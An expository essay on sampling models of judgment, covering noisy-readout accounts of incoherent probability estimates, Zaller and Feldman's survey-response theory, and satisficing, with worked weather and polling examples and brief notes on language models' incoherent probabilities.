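# Sampling models of judgment: can incoherent answers be noisy readouts of coherent beliefs?

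## What would it mean for incoherent answers to come from coherent beliefs?

Sampling models of judgment, which come mostly from psychology and political science, hold that people seldom keep finished answers in memory. When someone asks a person for an opinion or a probability, she calls to mind a few relevant memories, imagined cases or reasons and answers from that small sample. On another day, a different sample might lead her to a different answer. The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman used this idea to explain why many people change their stated opinions between interviews. There are two main versions for probabilities. In the probability-theory-plus-noise model, which Costello and Watts (2014) set out in *Surprisingly Rational*, people count remembered instances correctly except that they sometimes misread one. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*,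 propose instead that people draw a few samples and then adjust the result using a prior, an assumption about the event's probability that they held before sampling. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, applied both models to language models, whose stated probabilities also conflict with one another.

In both probability models, a person's answers can contradict each other even though the underlying probabilities do not. Suppose an interviewer asks a man how likely it is that a randomly chosen day will be rainy, and he says 42%. Some questions later, he says 34% for a day that is rainy and cold, and 18% for a day that is rainy and not cold. Every rainy day is either cold or not cold, so the last two answers should add up to 42%, but they add up to 52%.

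The mismatch could cost him money. If he will buy or sell one-dollar bets at the prices his answers imply, a trader can sell him a bet on "rainy and cold" for 34 cents and a bet on "rainy and not cold" for 18 cents, and buy from him a bet on "rainy" for 42 cents. She keeps the ten-cent difference whatever the weather, because if it rains she pays out one dollar and collects one dollar, and if it stays dry nobody pays anything.

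### Coherent and accurate

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability theory. Two of the rules do most of the work in this subject. The addition rule gives the probability that at least one of two events happens:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction is needed because adding P(A) to P(B) counts twice the cases where both happen. Under the conjunction rule, "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone, since every case of "A and B" is also a case of A. Researchers often rearrange such rules into a probability identity, an expression that adds and subtracts several probabilities and must equal zero if those probabilities are coherent. The man's three answers break the identity P(rainy and cold) + P(rainy and not cold) − P(rainy) = 0 by ten points.

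Coherence does not settle whether any single answer is right. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) note in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that, outside games of chance, probability theory only constrains how probabilities relate to one another, and two people with different knowledge may reasonably give the same event different probabilities. Coherent beliefs can also be wrong. Zhu and Griffiths use the example of someone who gives a fair coin a 0.6 chance of heads and a 0.4 chance of tails. The two numbers are coherent because they add up to 1, but both are inaccurate. Probabilities that match the true frequencies exactly, however, are always coherent. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set lies closer to the truth, a result that Zhu and Griffiths credit to the philosophers Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew. So incoherence guarantees some inaccuracy, but it doesn't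 show which answers are inaccurate.

### The weather on a random day

Costello and Watts asked students in Dublin for the probability that the weather on a randomly selected day in Ireland would be rainy, or cold and windy, or cloudy and not cold, and so on. Such questions have since become a standard test, and the example used throughout is an invented one. In it, 30% of days are rainy and cold, 10% are rainy and not cold, 20% are cold and not rainy, and 40% are neither. The middle column of the table is calculated from these four numbers. The right-hand column extends the man's answers to all six questions.

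| Event | Probability underneath | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Cold | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rainy and cold | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Rainy or cold (or both) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Cold and not rainy | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Rainy and not cold | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The middle column is coherent. It satisfies the addition rule (0.4 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.6), the two kinds of rainy day add up to 0.4 and the two kinds of cold day to 0.5, and "rainy and cold" is less probable than either "rainy" or "cold". The right-hand column also satisfies the addition rule exactly (0.42 + 0.50 − 0.34 = 0.58), but it breaks the identity for rainy days, so passing one check doesn't guarantee passing the others.

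The middle column represents the latent probability, written p, that this literature assumes lies behind the answers about each event. Costello and Watts define p as the estimate a person would give if recall were free of random error. The claim that people have coherent probabilities doesn't require them to know the addition rule, which few could state. Anyone who sorts a fixed stock of remembered days and counts them gets coherent proportions automatically, because each rainy and cold day also goes into the "rainy" pile. The readout turns p into a stated answer, and the sampling models attribute incoherence to this step.

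### Noise, bias and a handful of draws

Noise is variation between answers to the same question when nothing relevant has changed. Bias is the error that remains after averaging many answers. Here, error is measured relative to the person's latent probability p, not the event's actual frequency. For example, a woman whose latent probability of rain is 0.4 has an inaccurate belief if it rains on 30% of days in her town, but her readout is unbiased if her answers average 0.4.

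The simplest possible readout is a frequency. To judge how likely rain is, a person recalls N days at random, each independently of the others, counts the rainy ones and divides by N. Each recalled day is rainy with probability p, so the average answer over many repetitions is

mean = p

A single draw, scored 1 for rain and 0 for none, has variance p(1 − p). The variances of N independent draws add up to Np(1 − p), and dividing the count by N divides its variance by N², which leaves

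variance = p(1 − p) / N

With p = 0.4 and N = 5, the variance is 0.048, which gives a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The person can only answer in multiples of 20%, and she will say exactly 40% only about 35% of the time. About 8% of the time she will recall five dry days and answer 0%. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many samples. Zhu and colleagues cite Jacob Bernoulli's estimate that it takes more than 25,000 samples to be almost certain of landing within 2 percentage points of the right value.

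This readout produces incoherent answers from coherent beliefs without further assumptions. If the woman used the same five days for every question, her answers would be coherent because she would be sorting the same days each time. But Zhu and colleagues point out that it is unrealistic to expect people to recall the same examples each time. With five fresh days per question, the rainy-day identity has a standard deviation of about 33 points, so the man's ten-point gap would be unremarkable.

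A language model has a more literal source of noise. It writes a stated probability the way it writes any other text, by computing a probability for every possible next word from the question and the text so far, drawing one, and repeating until the number is complete. The temperature setting controls how random each draw is. Near 0 the model nearly always takes the most probable word, at 1 it draws in the proportions it learned in training, and higher settings make the probabilities more even. Potash (2026) notes in *Latent Coherence* that users cannot control the temperature of most current reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

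### Why averaging ought to help, and doesn't

Noise of the kind in these formulas averages out with repetition. Over 100 fresh rounds of questions, the average gap in the rainy-day identity should shrink to about 3 points above or below zero, and an average gap of ten points would be hard to attribute to chance. On this view, random error would add "nothing more than error variance centered around a normative response", a phrase Costello and Watts quote from the psychologists Shafir and LeBoeuf.

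People's errors instead lean in one direction. When Costello and Watts asked 66 students the weather questions, the same identity (the two parts minus the whole) averaged 26.5 points above zero on a 100-point scale across 594 sets of answers. If the errors had been only random scatter, about as many sets would have fallen below zero as above it.

The most famous systematic error is the conjunction fallacy, judging "A and B" more probable than A alone. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda to 142 undergraduates. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second statement. This violates the conjunction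 rule, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Another 119 students rated the likelihood of each statement on a nine-point scale, giving the feminist bank teller a mean of 5.6 and the bank teller 3.5. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people were not working with probabilities but judging how well each statement matched their picture of Linda, and adding feminism improves the match.

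Random error seems unsuited to explaining errors that lean one way, which is a problem for anyone who holds that the underlying beliefs are coherent. Sampling theorists reply that noise in counting the samples, or a sensible correction for having few of them, can shift the average answer as well as scatter it. Even if that works in principle, any set of conflicting answers could be called a noisy readout of something coherent, so the claim needs to make predictions that could prove false.

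### Three tests for a noisy readout

The scatter test is to ask the same question repeatedly, with nothing learned in between, and check whether the answers vary around a stable value. A man who gave the six answers in the right-hand column every time would be incoherent without being noisy, and sampling could not explain the incoherence unless he took an enormous number of draws. Answers that drift steadily in one direction would also fail, because they would not be readouts of a fixed p. For language models, Potash varies the wording ("What is the probability that", "How likely is it that", "Estimate the probability that") and separates the variation between wordings from persistent incoherence, which is the incoherence that remains after averaging out that variation.

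Persistent incoherence does not refute the noisy-readout claim, since the readout may be biased as well as noisy. To pass the single-correction test, the averaged answers must become coherent under one correction that is the same for every event. Suppose the man's six answers are his averages, and each is moved a quarter further from 0.5. His 0.42 for rain is 0.08 below 0.5, so it moves to 0.10 below, which is 0.40. His 0.34 becomes 0.30 and his 0.18 becomes 0.10. All six corrected answers match the middle column of the table.

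This is a test because a single correction has to work for every answer. With a separate adjustment for each question, any answers could be made coherent. Here there are six answers. A coherent set for two events has three free numbers and the correction adds a fourth, which leaves two constraints that the answers could violate. Suppose the man had said 0.10 for "rainy and not cold" and kept his other answers. Every distance from 0.5 would now have to grow by about 4% to repair the identity for rainy days, but by 25% to repair the one for cold days, so no single correction would work. Costello and Watts's original model uses the same misreading rate for all events, and the original Bayesian sampler uses the same prior for all events. Later versions of the noise model allow a noisier readout for "and" and "or" questions than for simple ones, as does the Bayesian sampler when needed. That seems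 psychologically reasonable, but it makes the test easier to pass.

Some incoherent answers are clearly not noisy readouts of coherent beliefs. Potash gave the language model DeepSeek V4-Pro a table of 300 batteries from two production lines and asked how likely a battery would be to keep more than 80% of its capacity if technicians charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. The model answered 0.6735. Its answers about the parts (the share of batteries from each line, and how slowly charged batteries from each line fared) were all correct and imply 0.605. The model's answer matches, to four decimal places, the success rate among the batteries that technicians had in fact charged slowly, most of which came from the line that did better under slow charging. This looks like a correct answer to a different question. A correction that fixed it would spoil the correct answers about the parts.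 This is one answer to one item, so it tells us little about how often models make this mistake.

Even if the coherent numbers pass both of these tests, they may only summarize the answers used to fit them. The new-prediction test therefore requires the recovered probabilities to predict something that was not used to fit them. In the weather example, if the latent probabilities are 0.3 for "rainy and cold" and 0.4 for "rainy", the probability that a rainy day is also cold must be 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. One can ask the man for this probability and check whether his answer looks like a noisy readout of 0.75. Zhu and colleagues also found such conditional questions useful because their model and Costello and Watts's can predict different average answers to them, even though the two models predict the same averages for all six events in the table.

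Costello and Watts came fairly close to a test of this kind. They estimated each student's misreading rate from six probability identities and found that students with higher rates also committed the conjunction fallacy more often (a correlation of 0.57). But part of this correlation is arithmetic, because both quantities came from the same answers, and a high answer for "A and B" raises the values of four of the six identities while also making a conjunction fallacy more likely. They also predicted how often people err, which is a weaker result than predicting an answer from the recovered probabilities.

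## How can a survey answer be a sample of what comes to mind?

Political scientists have found unstable answers in opinion polls, where people choose a side instead of naming a probability. The National Election Studies, an academic survey of American voters, asked the same people in January and June 1980 whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia, and whether the government should provide fewer services to reduce spending. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, sorted the answers into two opposing sides, a middle position and "unsure". Only about half of the people gave answers in the same category both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Few switched sides (13% on Russia, 10% on services). Most changes were into or out of the middle and "unsure".

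Some of these people may really have changed their minds in the six months between interviews, and two interviews aren't enough to distinguish that from random movement. Surveys with three or five rounds make it easier to tell, because people who change their minds tend to keep their new view, while random answers go back and forth. Feldman's earlier analysis of such surveys suggested that almost all of the instability is random.

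Zaller and Feldman also wanted to explain why seemingly trivial features of a questionnaire change the results for a whole population. In one Cold War experiment, 37% of one half of the sample were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. Interviewers first asked the other half whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favored, and 73% of that half then agreed to admit the Russians. In 1986 a *New York Times* poll put President Reagan's approval among black Americans at 37%, and a *Washington Post* poll soon afterward put it at 23%. The *Post* used black interviewers, who told people they were taking part in a study of the attitudes of black Americans.

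### Three axioms

Zaller and Feldman started from long interviews about equality that the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild held with 28 people. One of them, whom she calls Vincent Sartori, could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought that most of the rich didn't deserve their money, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats" who refused to work. He had reasons on both sides, so it would be odd to say either that he had no opinion or that he had one settled opinion which Hochschild had failed to measure. Zaller and Feldman call such a reason a consideration, meaning anything that might lead a person to decide an issue one way or the other.

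The ambivalence axiom holds that most people have opposing considerations on most issues. According to the response axiom, people answer a survey question by averaging across the considerations that happen to be salient at that moment. Under the accessibility axiom, salience depends partly on chance, because people sample their considerations at random but are somewhat more likely to sample ones they have thought about recently.

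All of the axioms are needed to explain why people's answers change and why question order matters. If people had reasons on only one side, every sample would favor that side and nobody's answer would change. If people always recalled the same reasons, they would repeat the same answer however ambivalent they were. And if recent thoughts were no more likely to come to mind, it wouldn't matter which question came first. The response axiom also predicts whose answers will be steady. Someone who often thinks about an issue has many considerations to average over, while someone in a hurry, asked about a topic she rarely thinks about, may answer from the only one that occurs to her.

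Suppose that 60% of a woman's considerations favor more government services and 40% oppose them, that she samples an odd number of them independently, and that the majority decides her answer. With one consideration she says "favor" with probability 0.6. With three, she says it when all three are favorable or when exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If q is a respondent's chance of saying "favor" at each of two interviews, her answers disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), because she can switch in either direction.

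| Considerations sampled | Chance of "favor" | Two interviews disagree | Chance of "favor" when the question mentions taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 48% | 0.429 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 46% | 0.394 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 43% | 0.368 |

Sampling more considerations makes her answers only a little more consistent. She would need about 40 considerations to say "favor" nine times out of ten, and the people in Zaller and Feldman's study typically offered three or four remarks per issue. The balance of her considerations matters much more. In Zaller and Feldman's example, one person has 80% liberal considerations and another has 80% conservative ones, and each answers from a single draw. Each gives her usual answer 80% of the time, so her answers in two interviews differ 32% of the time.

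Now suppose that 1,000 people all have the woman's 60/40 mix and each sample three considerations in each poll. About 648 say "favor" in May and about 648 in June, but about 456 change their answer, roughly 228 in each direction. So a poll's totals can stay steady while nearly half the respondents switch sides.

The last column of the table is for a question that mentions taxes. Suppose half of the woman's opposing considerations (20% of the total) concern taxes, and the mention makes each of these three times as likely to come to mind. The favorable share of what she samples drops from 60 in 100 to 60 in 140, or 0.43. Mentioning taxes lowers her chance of saying "favor" by 17 points if she samples one consideration, 25 points if she samples three and 31 if she samples five. The effect grows because larger samples are less noisy, so her answer follows the slanted mix more closely. Unlike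 the switching, this effect doesn't cancel across a thousand people, since the wording pushes all of them the same way.

I made up the factor of three for this example. The axioms specify only "somewhat more likely", so they can fit a wording effect of almost any size after the fact. They make a more specific prediction about whose answers should change. A person whose considerations are nearly all on one side will give the same answer even if a new thought gets into the sample, so the effect should be concentrated among ambivalent people. The psychologist Roger Tourangeau and colleagues had reported in 1989 that question order affected only people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it very important. The average shift in these groups was 19 percentage points, ranging from 4 points on abortion to 36 on defense spending.

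### Asking people what came to mind

Most earlier evidence on unstable opinions consisted only of people's answers. Zaller and Feldman tried to measure the considerations as well, in a 1987 pilot study for the National Election Studies. Interviewers telephoned 457 people in May and reached 360 of them again in June. They asked whether government should guarantee everyone a job and a good standard of living, whether it should provide more or fewer services, and whether it should make special efforts to help black Americans.

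Half of the respondents answered each question first, and interviewers then asked them what had gone through their minds. The other half heard the question but had to say what came to mind before answering it. For instance, interviewers asked them what came to mind about government making sure that every person has a good standard of living, and then about letting each person get ahead on their own. Coders at the University of Michigan judged which side of the issue, if any, each remark favored. About three quarters of the remarks clearly favored one side. In a check on about a tenth of the interviews, two coders differed in 10% to 15% of cases.

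Zaller and Feldman scored conflict by counting pairs of opposing remarks, so someone who made three liberal remarks and two conservative ones scored two. Among those who explained themselves after answering, 26% to 42% (depending on the issue) made at least one such pair across the two interviews. Among those who had to stop and think, 63% to 71% did. Also counting people who said things like "That's a tough question" or made a single two-sided remark raised the figures to between 36% and 48% for the first group and about 75% for the second.

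I would trust the lower figures more, as a minimum. People explaining an answer they have just given tend to mention the reasons for it, so this method misses some ambivalence, as Zaller and Feldman point out. But the stop-and-think questions covered each side separately, which practically invites a person to say something for both. Neither method measures how much people cared about what they mentioned. Still, even the lower figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that ambivalence is rare.

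People's remarks also correlated with their answers within an interview, at about 0.70 on average when the remarks came after the answers and about 0.40 when they came first. There might have been no correlation, since psychologists had found cases in which the thoughts people listed were unrelated to their evaluations, apparently because people were recalling an attitude they had formed earlier and had forgotten the reasons for it. Zaller and Feldman attribute most of the gap between 0.70 and 0.40 to errors in coding the answers. I suspect some of it comes from people justifying answers they had already given.

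The more important test was whether people who made conflicting remarks gave less stable answers. If a person's considerations are evenly divided, she should repeat her answer half of the time, and if they are all on one side, she should always repeat it. Zaller and Feldman took the absolute difference between the numbers of liberal and conservative remarks a person made over both interviews, and divided it by her total number of liberal, conservative and ambivalent remarks. The result is 0 for an even split and 1 when all the remarks are on one side. The table gives the share of people at each extreme who answered the same way in May and June.

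| Issue | Remarks after answering: evenly split | Remarks after answering: one-sided | Remarks before answering: evenly split | Remarks before answering: one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job guarantees | 50% | 91% | 63% | 88% |
| Government services | 59% | 87% | 54% | 73% |
| Aid to black Americans | 57% | 96% | 57% | 88% |

The evenly split groups are near 50%, though they contain only 7 to 16 people each. The one-sided groups are clearly steadier but fall short of 100%, with the largest shortfall among people who had to stop and think. Zaller and Feldman attribute the shortfall mainly to coding errors, and they found the relationship weakest on the items where coders had the most trouble classifying remarks.

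The columns for remarks made after answering have a more serious problem. Someone who says "more services" in May and "fewer services" in June, and explains her answer each time, will almost automatically make remarks on both sides, whatever caused the change. Part of this relationship is therefore built into the method. Remarks made before answering are less vulnerable to this problem. For them the relationship is weaker but still present, although on the services question it just misses conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07).

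### The draws are not independent

Zaller and Feldman found that conflict among a person's remarks in a single interview barely predicted whether that person's answer would change. I think this is the study's most informative result, because if those remarks were independent draws from a person's stock of considerations, people who gave reasons on both sides in May should have been noticeably more likely to switch by June.

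One teacher's answers suggest what may have happened instead. In May the teacher emphatically favored more government spending, saying that schools were in crisis and any cuts would hurt them further. A month later the teacher wanted spending cuts, saying that government was too big, and didn't mention the schools. The teacher showed no sign of conflict in either interview. Zaller and Feldman suggest that once the teacher began to see the question as being about schools, or about bloated government, this framing blocked thoughts about the other.

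On this reading, the first idea that comes to mind brings others like it, so four remarks from one interview may carry little more information than a single draw. The teacher then belongs in the top row of the first table, where answers are least steady, no matter how much he or she has to say. In an earlier report on the same interviews, *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1987) argued that the evidence, though not conclusive, fitted a single dominant consideration better than an average over many. The 1992 response axiom allows for either possibility.

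The clumps may also help to explain the model's one clear failure. Under the model, stopping to think should bring more considerations to mind and so make answers steadier, but it seemed to make the least politically aware people's answers less steady. Their May and June answers on job guarantees correlated at 0.45 if they had to stop and think and 0.68 if they did not. On aid to black Americans, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.79. Stopping to think had no consistent effect on the stability of the most aware people's answers, although it did bring those answers closer to their general ideology.

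The two groups weren't fully comparable, because only the people who answered first could choose a "no interest" option. Among the least aware people, 38% of that group gave no opinion, compared with 4% of the other group, so those in the first group who did answer probably had firmer views. But the reversal could be real. In experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues, asking people to explain their attitudes made the attitudes they reported less reliable. Wilson's explanation is that people oversample the reasons that are easy to put into words and undersample their feelings. Like the mention of taxes, this would slant the sample, and drawing more considerations in the same way wouldn't correct the slant.

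### Where considerations come from

The three axioms take a person's mix of considerations as given. Zaller added an account of how that mix forms in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), which sets out the Receive-Accept-Sample model. A course handout, *John Zaller's RAS Model*, lists the model's axioms, and the two new ones concern political messages. People who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to receive messages about it, meaning that they come across and understand them. People also resist arguments that conflict with their predispositions, but only if they have enough background knowledge to notice the conflict. Whatever they accept becomes a consideration, and they then answer questions much as the earlier axioms describe.

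Engagement makes people more likely to hear a message but also better at resisting it, so messages can have their largest effect on moderately engaged people. Suppose a president campaigns for a policy that goes against the outlook of the other party's voters. If the least engaged of these voters take in the message 20% of the time and accept it 80% of the time when they do, 16% of them end up with a new consideration in the policy's favor. For moderately engaged voters, with rates of 60% and 60%, the share is 36%. For the most engaged, with rates of 90% and 20%, it is 18%. These percentages are invented, but the effect is largest in the middle whenever reception rises and acceptance falls steeply enough with engagement.

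The book offers a second reason why politically aware people give steadier answers. They have more considerations to draw on, and they filter out opposing messages, which makes those considerations more one-sided. A person with a 90/10 mix who samples three considerations will contradict herself in about 5% of pairs of interviews, compared with 46% for the woman with a 60/40 mix.

Twenty years later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) still considered the core of the model sound but thought he had overstated the importance of what it explains. His 1992 book is about survey answers that follow the cues of political leaders. It largely leaves out opinions that leaders can't easily shape, such as fear of communism or hatred of taxes, and voters who care about one narrow issue or a group's interests. He also took seriously a finding by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz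 that voters adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when they vote.

Averaging many samples of the considerations a person has today gives, at best, an estimate of that person's opinion today. In an example from Zaller, only 18% of Americans said in 1988 that the United States should send troops if Iran attacked Saudi Arabia. Less than two years later, when Iraq had invaded Kuwait and was threatening Saudi Arabia, more than 75% favored sending troops. Asking people repeatedly in 1988 would not have revealed the later opinion, because they could not anticipate what they would think in a real crisis.

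Zaller also wrote of the random variation his model was built to explain, "I do not believe that I got to the bottom of it." When interviewers asked people about government services on a seven-point scale in 1990 and again in 1992, 22% chose the same point both times and another 32% stayed on the same side or near the middle. Another 17% gave clearly different opinions, and 21% had an opinion in only one interview.

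### Easy answers

Perhaps many people don't consult their considerations at all. The psychologist Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, describes a careful respondent as someone who interprets the question, searches her memory, combines what she finds into a judgment and picks the option that fits it. Repeating this for dozens of questions from a stranger is a lot of work, so many people satisfice, meaning they settle for an answer that is good enough. Krosnick expects more satisficing when the question is difficult or the respondent is less able or less motivated.

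In what Krosnick calls weak satisficing, people go through all the steps of answering a question, but carelessly. Asked whether she agrees with a statement, a respondent may look first for reasons to agree and get tired before she has looked for reasons to disagree. This is compatible with Zaller and Feldman's model, because she has answered from a small sample of considerations, slanted by the order of her search.

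Strong satisficing is the real alternative to the sampling account. The respondent takes a cue from the question instead of searching her memory, for example by agreeing out of politeness. Her answers could be very stable over many interviews, but their average would reflect her politeness rather than her views on the subject.

Answers to a statement and its reversal can help separate random sampling from a tendency to agree. Suppose someone samples her considerations afresh for each version and agrees with the original with probability q. She then agrees with the reversal with probability 1 − q. The probability that she agrees with both is q(1 − q), and the probability that she disagrees with both is (1 − q)q. Random sampling alone should therefore produce the two contradictions equally often. Averaging over seven studies, Krosnick reports that 22% of people agreed with both and 10% disagreed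 with both. Something therefore pushes people toward agreement, and other kinds of evidence also suggest an effect of about 10 percentage points.

This tendency is more common among people with weaker cognitive skills, on difficult questions and late in a questionnaire, as Krosnick's account predicts. However, it is not more common among people who care less about the topic or have weaker feelings about it, even though they should be less motivated to think. A one-sided search of memory would also produce agreement, so the tendency doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from skipping memory. Strong satisficing also can't be the main explanation for answers in the 1987 interviews, because people's remarks predicted their answers even when the remarks came first. My guess is that most people do sample something, and that some of the slant in polls comes from people who don't.

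An older rival theory, which the political scientist Christopher Achen proposed in 1975, holds that most people have a fixed true attitude but give varying answers because they struggle to match it to vague questions. Later researchers usually found that better-informed people give steadier answers, but that much of the randomness remains even among them. Zaller takes this as evidence that vague questions and weakly developed attitudes both contribute.

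### Reasons are not instances

The considerations in Zaller and Feldman's model don't nest inside one another as the remembered days in the weather example do, which limits what we can learn about incoherence from their model. Every cold, rainy day is also a rainy day, but a reason to spend more on schools need not be a reason to favor more government spending overall. Someone may also have good reasons for wanting both lower taxes and better services. In 1961 the political scientist V. O. Key described many Americans who wanted both. He thought this made trouble for the people who had to write the budget but was entirely consistent as a matter of each person's self-interest.

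So these survey answers can't violate a probability identity the way the man's answers about rain did. People can contradict themselves, for example by agreeing with both a statement and its reversal, but no rule of probability determines how often a person should favor one policy given how often she favors another. The evidence for this model therefore can't show that people's underlying probabilities are coherent.

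Like the probability models, this model has a stable average beneath unstable answers. As long as the woman's considerations and the wording of the question stay the same, the proportion of interviews in which she says "favor" will settle to a fixed number. Zaller and Feldman reject the idea that most people have a "true attitude", but they hold that most opinions have "both a central tendency and a variance". It seems fair to call the central tendency latent, since no single interview reveals it. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder found in 2008 that averaging over many survey items makes people's attitudes look much more stable, and Zaller accepts that result.

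Inferring the considerations from the answers is harder. If the woman samples five considerations at a time, she will say "favor" in 68% of interviews although only 60% of her considerations are favorable. We would need to know how many she samples to recover the 60%. If the question mentions taxes, she will say "favor" in only 37% of interviews.

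## How can random noise produce systematic errors in probability judgment?

In the model that Costello and Watts published in 2014, people estimate probabilities by counting remembered events. To judge how often it rains, a woman counts the rainy days she remembers and divides by the total number of days she remembers. Each time she looks at a remembered day, she has the same chance d, the misreading rate, of reading a rainy day as dry or a dry day as rainy. These mistakes don't cancel out, because she usually remembers more days of one kind than of the other.

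In the weather example, 10% of days are rainy and not cold. Suppose she remembers 100 days and misreads one in ten. She leaves out about one of the 10 days that fit the description and wrongly counts about nine of the 90 that don't, so her total is about 18 instead of 10.

### The average answer

Let p be the latent probability, which in this model is the proportion of remembered days on which the event really happened. A day ends up in the count if it fits and she reads it correctly, which has probability p(1 − d), or if it doesn't fit and she misreads it, which has probability (1 − p)d. Adding the two gives

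average answer = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

Subtracting 0.5 from both sides shows what the noise does:

average answer − 0.5 = (1 − 2d)(p − 0.5)

Each average answer lies on the same side of 0.5 as p, but its distance from 0.5 is smaller by a factor that is the same for all events. With d = 0.1, that distance is 0.8 times the distance between p and 0.5. The six latent probabilities in the weather example then produce average answers of 0.42 (rainy), 0.50 (cold), 0.34 (both), 0.58 (either), 0.26 (cold and not rainy) and 0.18 (rainy and not cold), which are the answers the man gave earlier. Moving them a quarter further from 0.5 undid the distortion because 1/0.8 = 1.25. At d = 0.5, a person would be reading days at random and would average 50% on every question, so d must be below 0.5 in the model.

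Costello and Watts use d to stand for every source of random error, including errors in perceiving events, storing them and recalling them. They don't claim that people literally label each day in memory as rainy or not. Zhu and colleagues derive the same formula from a prior, without any misreading.

### Estimates that are too moderate

Psychologists call the tendency to avoid extreme probabilities conservatism. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found in 1978 that people overestimate how often rare causes of death occur and underestimate the common ones. Ido Erev and colleagues found the same pattern in 1994 when people estimated the probability of events in a video game they had played. In the noise model, the average error is d(1 − 2p), so it is zero at a probability of 0.5 and grows towards both ends of the scale. With d = 0.1, an event that happened on 2% of remembered occasions gets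 an average estimate of 11.6%, and one that happened on 98% gets 88.4%.

The video game provides cleaner evidence than the causes of death. People may overestimate rare causes of death because newspapers report them disproportionately often. Their memories would then be unrepresentative, even if they counted them accurately. Players of the game saw the events themselves rather than reading about them.

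The same formula explains why the probabilities people give to the parts of an event add up to more than the probability they give to the whole. Suppose an event splits into n parts that can't occur together. Each part's average answer includes its own d, but the answer for the whole includes only one, so the parts add up to (n − 1)d more than the whole. In the weather example, the four kinds of day (rainy and cold, rainy only, cold only, neither) get average answers of 0.34, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.42, which add up to 1.20. The woman's average answer for "any kind of weather at all" would be 0.90, because she would still misread a tenth of her days. The difference is 0.30, or 3d.

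Two complementary events are an exception, because the averages for "rainy" (0.42) and "not rainy" (0.58) add up to exactly 1. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that people's answers also have the right sum on average for two complementary events, and too large a sum when there are more parts.

This exception supports the assumption that misreading is equally likely in both directions. If the woman instead missed a fitting day with probability a and wrongly counted a day that doesn't fit with probability b, her average answer would be (1 − a − b)p + b, which pulls estimates towards b/(a + b) instead of 0.5. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.15, the pull would be towards 0.75, and her answers for "rainy" and "not rainy" would add up to 1 − a + b, or 1.10. The pull towards the middle of the scale therefore depends on the noise being symmetric.

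### Where the bias cancels

Conservatism was known long before 2014, and other researchers had already explained it by random error. Costello and Watts's new predictions concern probability identities. In any identity, each probability that is added brings one extra d to the average, and each one that is subtracted takes one away. The rest of the expression is (1 − 2d) times an identity that equals zero for coherent probabilities, so it vanishes. For the addition rule this gives

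Z1 = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

average of Z1 = (1 − 2d) × 0 + d + d − d − d = 0

Each of the four answers is biased, but the biases cancel. If two probabilities are added and one is subtracted, one d is left over:

Z3 = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

average of Z3 = (1 − 2d) × 0 + d + d − d = d

With three added and one subtracted, two are left over:

Z7 = P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B)

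average of Z7 = (1 − 2d) × 0 + 3d − d = 2d

The predictions hold for any pair of events, whether or not one makes the other more likely. In the weather example, Z1 is 0.42 + 0.50 − 0.34 − 0.58 = 0, Z3 is 0.42 + 0.26 − 0.58 = 0.10, and Z7 is 0.18 + 0.26 + 0.34 − 0.58 = 0.20. The table lists the eight identities that researchers use, numbered as in Zhu and Griffiths. The results are from the second of Costello and Watts's two experiments, on a 100-point scale.

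| Identity | Expression | Predicted average | Mean, 2014 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z1 | P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | −3.9 | 27.7 |
| Z2 | P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B) | 0 | 3.8 | 30.1 |
| Z3 | P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | d | 25.4 | 31.5 |
| Z4 | P(B) + P(A and not B) − P(A or B) | d | 22.5 | 28.3 |
| Z5 | P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A) | d | 26.5 | 28.0 |
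| Z6 | P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(B) | d | 26.2 | 29.1 |
| Z7 | P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2d | 48.7 | 42.2 |
| Z8 | P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + 2P(A and B) − P(A) − P(B) | 2d | 52.7 | 50.0 |

### The 2014 experiments

Costello and Watts first tested Z1 on data from an earlier study, in which Costello had asked 83 people about 12 pairs of weather events. Each pair combined one of "cloudy", "windy", "sunny" and "thundery" with one of "cold", "frosty" and "sleety". About half the people gave the probability that a random day in Ireland would have that weather, and the others estimated how many of 100 random days would. The wording made little difference, so the analysis combines the two groups. Across 996 sets of four answers, Z1 averaged 0.66 points with a standard deviation of 27.1. In the same data, people rated a conjunction as more probable than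 one of its parts in 49% of cases, and those who did this more often had Z1 averages no further from zero.

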